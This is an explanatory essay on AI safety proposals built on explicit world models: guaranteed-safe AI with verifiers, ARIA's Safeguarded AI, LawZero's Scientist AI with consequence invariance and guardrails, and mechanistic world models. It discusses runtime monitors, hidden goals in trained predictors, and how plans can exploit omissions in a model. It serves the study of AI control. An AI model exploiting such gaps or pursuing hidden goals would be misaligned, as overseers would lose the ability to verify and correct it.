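- The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance by limiting the probability of harm to a person.
- The verifier checks the system against the other two parts. It produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability that it won't.

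One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would rule out any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a set limit. The AI system can remain opaque, because people need to understand only the world model and the specification. These may be easier to understand than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

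Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because test results apply only to conditions like those tested. If a driverless car travels a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while its surroundings stay the same. Other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof also fails to cover this change if the world model leaves it out.

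A proof that a system is safe applies to the real world only as far as the world model is right. Suppose a forester's specification requires growth of at least 10, and the model says that growth is twice the units of water (y = 2W). For the site at 18 degrees with 8 units of water, the verifier correctly proves that growth will be 16 under the model. The tree actually grows 7, because the model has no heat term. Similar failures have happened in computing, where attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

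The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
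| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

The obvious objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough model of an open setting that includes people, economies and ecosystems. Checking one would also be hard, since people struggle to review even ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may not be able to write such models by hand, but they give three replies.

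One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a system that it proves safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1% per year, a proof that covers 80 years of forestry guarantees safety with a probability of only about 45%. If ε is 0.1%, the probability is about 92%. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate ε, and there are no records from the climate of 2090 to base the estimate on.

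A cautious model can avoid some of this difficulty by covering a range of possibilities, and the verifier must then show that all of them are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which no readable model is likely to predict accurately. In the tree example, the records stop at 14 degrees, so a cautious model might allow any growth from 0 to 2W above that temperature. At the hot site, the range is 0 to 16. The verifier can't prove that growth will reach 10, so it rejects the site, even if nobody has thought of heat damage.

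This is the most convincing answer to the objection, because a cautious model's ranges only have to include the true value. But if the ranges are wide, the verifier may approve very little, and might reject every species for 2090. Someone also has to know where to widen them. If beetles start breeding faster at 12 degrees and nobody anticipated it, the model's range there will still be narrow, and the verifier will approve sites where trees die.

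Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing. The theorems on capable agents imply that such a system contains a world model, but it may be in a form nobody can read. The verifier also needs a broader model than the system does, because it has to cover every way of causing harm and not just the system's own plans.

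Defenders of these plans can still reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that people can at least challenge those beliefs when the model is explicit. This is a real advantage over hidden assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

This plan relies more on the model including every mechanism that matters than on the other three premises behind the case for causal models. An omission is especially dangerous if the AI system searches through many plans, because it may choose one that scores well only due to the omission (model exploitation).

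Dalrymple and colleagues propose detecting such a failure by monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup system takes over. A driverless car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway, so the backup must bring it to a safe state while assuming less about its surroundings. Developers could also approve a system for a limited time and then verify it again. These measures work if the first sign of trouble comes before serious harm. A car may have time to pull over, but a forester might not learn for decades that a stand of trees is failing.

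### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

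The programme changed course from late 2025. Its director, Nora Ammann, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026). First, AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for mathematical assurance. It also cancelled the original machine-learning strand. Second, international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

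The new tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The agents find the proofs, and a small, trusted program checks them. One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles. For example, if a controller halves an error x at every step, x² is a Lyapunov function. As the error falls from 8 to 4 to 2, x² falls from 64 to 16 to 4. Finding a suitable function for a power grid may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. The check still assumes that the equations for the grid are correct.

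Cybersecurity is the first application, partly because AI is making attacks easier and partly because there is a precedent. In the American HACMS programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software suits this approach because its rules are already written down, so a model can include nearly all of them.

Possible later applications include power grids, medical devices and ecological modelling. For scientific models, Ammann expects that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, but a forest model can be consistent and still leave out the effect of heat.

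The stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the change is not evidence that good models of open settings are impossible. But we will probably now learn less about whether they are possible from the programme, which ends in 2027. The programme still relies on complete models, and Ammann notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions and monitors that report when observations don't fit the model.

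### A predictor that weighs hypotheses

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI system with no goals of its own. It worries that systems trained to imitate people and win their approval may acquire goals that nobody intended. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the alternative, a predictor that receives a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true.

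Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail:

1. A program sorts the training data into facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, and records of what people said. The claim that a drug works becomes "this author wrote that the drug works".
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that might account for the records. When someone has made a claim, one of these must be that the claim is true.
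3. The Predictor estimates how probable each hypothesis is, and the system can average over several sets of hypotheses to answer a question.

The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a starting belief, called the prior, and the data. In a simple case,

P(statement given data) = Σ P(statement given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis given data)

Suppose one hypothesis is that a tree's growth is twice the water it receives (y = 2W), and another adds heat damage above 15 degrees. The records stop at 14 degrees, so both fit equally well. The prior favours simpler hypotheses, and might give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The Predictor then assigns an 80% probability that a tree at 18 degrees with 8 units of water will grow by at least 10, but the tree grows by only 7.

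The Predictor's answer is honest and at least allows for heat damage, but more records from cool sites would not improve it. A real system would also have data on what people have written about heat and trees, which should raise the probability of the second hypothesis.

### Predicting without steering

LawZero requires "consequence invariance", which means that nothing in training rewards or selects a predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Otherwise, the predictor could have an incentive to make its predictions come true, like a footballer who predicts his own team's defeat and then plays badly. The Predictor can still forecast the results of its answers if someone asks.

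The formal definition uses swaps between possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, with the past left unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of "up" makes an upward move more likely. Up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives "up" a 70% chance at −3 must give it 30% at 3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because that would require favouring "up" at both −3 and 3. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist.

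A guardrail checks each answer before the user sees it. It estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the figure.

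Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, meaning one that causes too much harm even with the guardrail. The main theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million.

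To explain why R should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But errors are often not independent, since one false belief about what harms people could cause thousands of misjudgements. The researchers call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R, so the theorem shows what must be small for the system to be safe, but not whether it is small.

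### What does Scientist AI guarantee in new conditions?

The theorem gives little protection when the world behaves in unexpected ways. It defines danger by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also warn that the Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, much as an established theory can fail when scientists first test it in a new regime.

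Their requirements closely match the premises of the causal argument:

| Premise | Matching requirement |
|---|---|
| The mechanism stays the same | Every future event follows a mechanism that also governed some past event |
| The model includes every mechanism that matters | At least one of the candidate causal models is correct |
| The evidence pins down the parameters | As data accumulate, they reveal all that observation can reveal about the causes |
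| The modeller knows the inputs | None, because the Predictor can treat unknown inputs as uncertain |

In a new climate, the plan relies most on mechanisms staying the same. That assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics but less so for the rules ecologists use. A fixed rule about respiration fails when leaves acclimate to warmth, though some deeper biological rule may still hold. The Predictor could include the deeper rule as a hypothesis, but past records might not contain enough evidence to favour it.

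If a mechanism did change, the forecasts would start to fail, but consequence invariance limits how developers can respond. They are not allowed to pick the version of the Predictor whose published forecasts turned out best, because that would reward it for the results of its answers. They can, however, add the new observations to the data for a later training run. The Predictor would therefore adjust to the change only after someone had recorded the outcomes and retrained it.

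Bengio and colleagues propose a separate test for hidden goals, in which developers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its safety case depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. LawZero expects the Predictor's causal mechanisms to generalise to new situations, as scientific theories do, but has so far only proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

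### Can a system learn causes without acting?

Some critics of Scientist AI argue that a system can't learn causes unless it acts. For example, records of dry summers and beetle outbreaks may not show whether one causes the other or something else causes both, but an experiment could. They also argue that a system that can't explore will fall behind rivals that can.

They are right if the records come from one unchanging setting and the system makes no further assumptions. But the Predictor doesn't have to run experiments itself, because its data can include the results of experiments people have already run. Invariant causal prediction doesn't require the system to act either. Assumptions also help. Bengio and colleagues consider only causal models in which no cause comes later than its effect, and the Predictor can treat the many causal claims in human writing as hypotheses.

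They come closest to answering the critics when they discuss whether a competitive AI system must run experiments and gather information. They propose leaving this work to people, or to separate code that people can audit, and giving the Predictor only the results. This answers the objection wherever someone can do the experiment. Nobody can test a whole forest in the climate of 2090, but an AI system that acts would face the same limit.

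The solution also moves part of the safety problem to the choice of experiments. Choosing informative experiments is a kind of goal-directed behaviour, and the theorem covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a safe agent built around the Predictor to future work.

### A library of mechanisms

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn explicit causes from data. They intend these models for scientific discovery, not as a safety plan, but also expect them to be easier to interpret and adapt. They argue that causal structure must be built in during training, and cite a network that predicted orbits without learning gravity. That example is weaker now that Liu and colleagues have trained an ordinary transformer that computes the gravitational forces.

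A mechanistic world model would have three parts. Variables describe the state of a system, mechanisms are reusable rules for how kinds of variables affect one another, and bindings specify which variables each mechanism acts on. For instance, a mechanism for frost damage might need a temperature and a tissue. Bound to April nights and beech leaves, it would predict damage to a forest, and bound to apple blossom, damage to an orchard. Training would look for the model that minimises

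complexity + failure to reuse mechanisms + prediction errors in all environments

The paper reports no experiments. Existing systems provide some of the parts, but none combines them all. Those that write mechanisms as programs have worked only in simple, game-like worlds. Nobody knows in general when data are enough to identify the right variables and mechanisms. Current benchmarks can't show whether a system has found them, because that requires test worlds whose mechanisms researchers already know. Posner and colleagues accept that larger predictive models might develop some of the same abilities without special design.

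The proposal assumes that mechanisms stay roughly the same from one setting to another, with only a few changing at a time. If one did change, prediction errors should show which one, and the system could revise it and leave the rest alone. But the errors may have several explanations. When the tree at 18 degrees grows 7 instead of 16, the system could add a mechanism for heat damage or conclude that someone mismeasured the water. That single observation fits both explanations, and a system that prefers simple models would tend to blame the measurement. Posner and colleagues list when to add or revise a mechanism as an unsolved problem.
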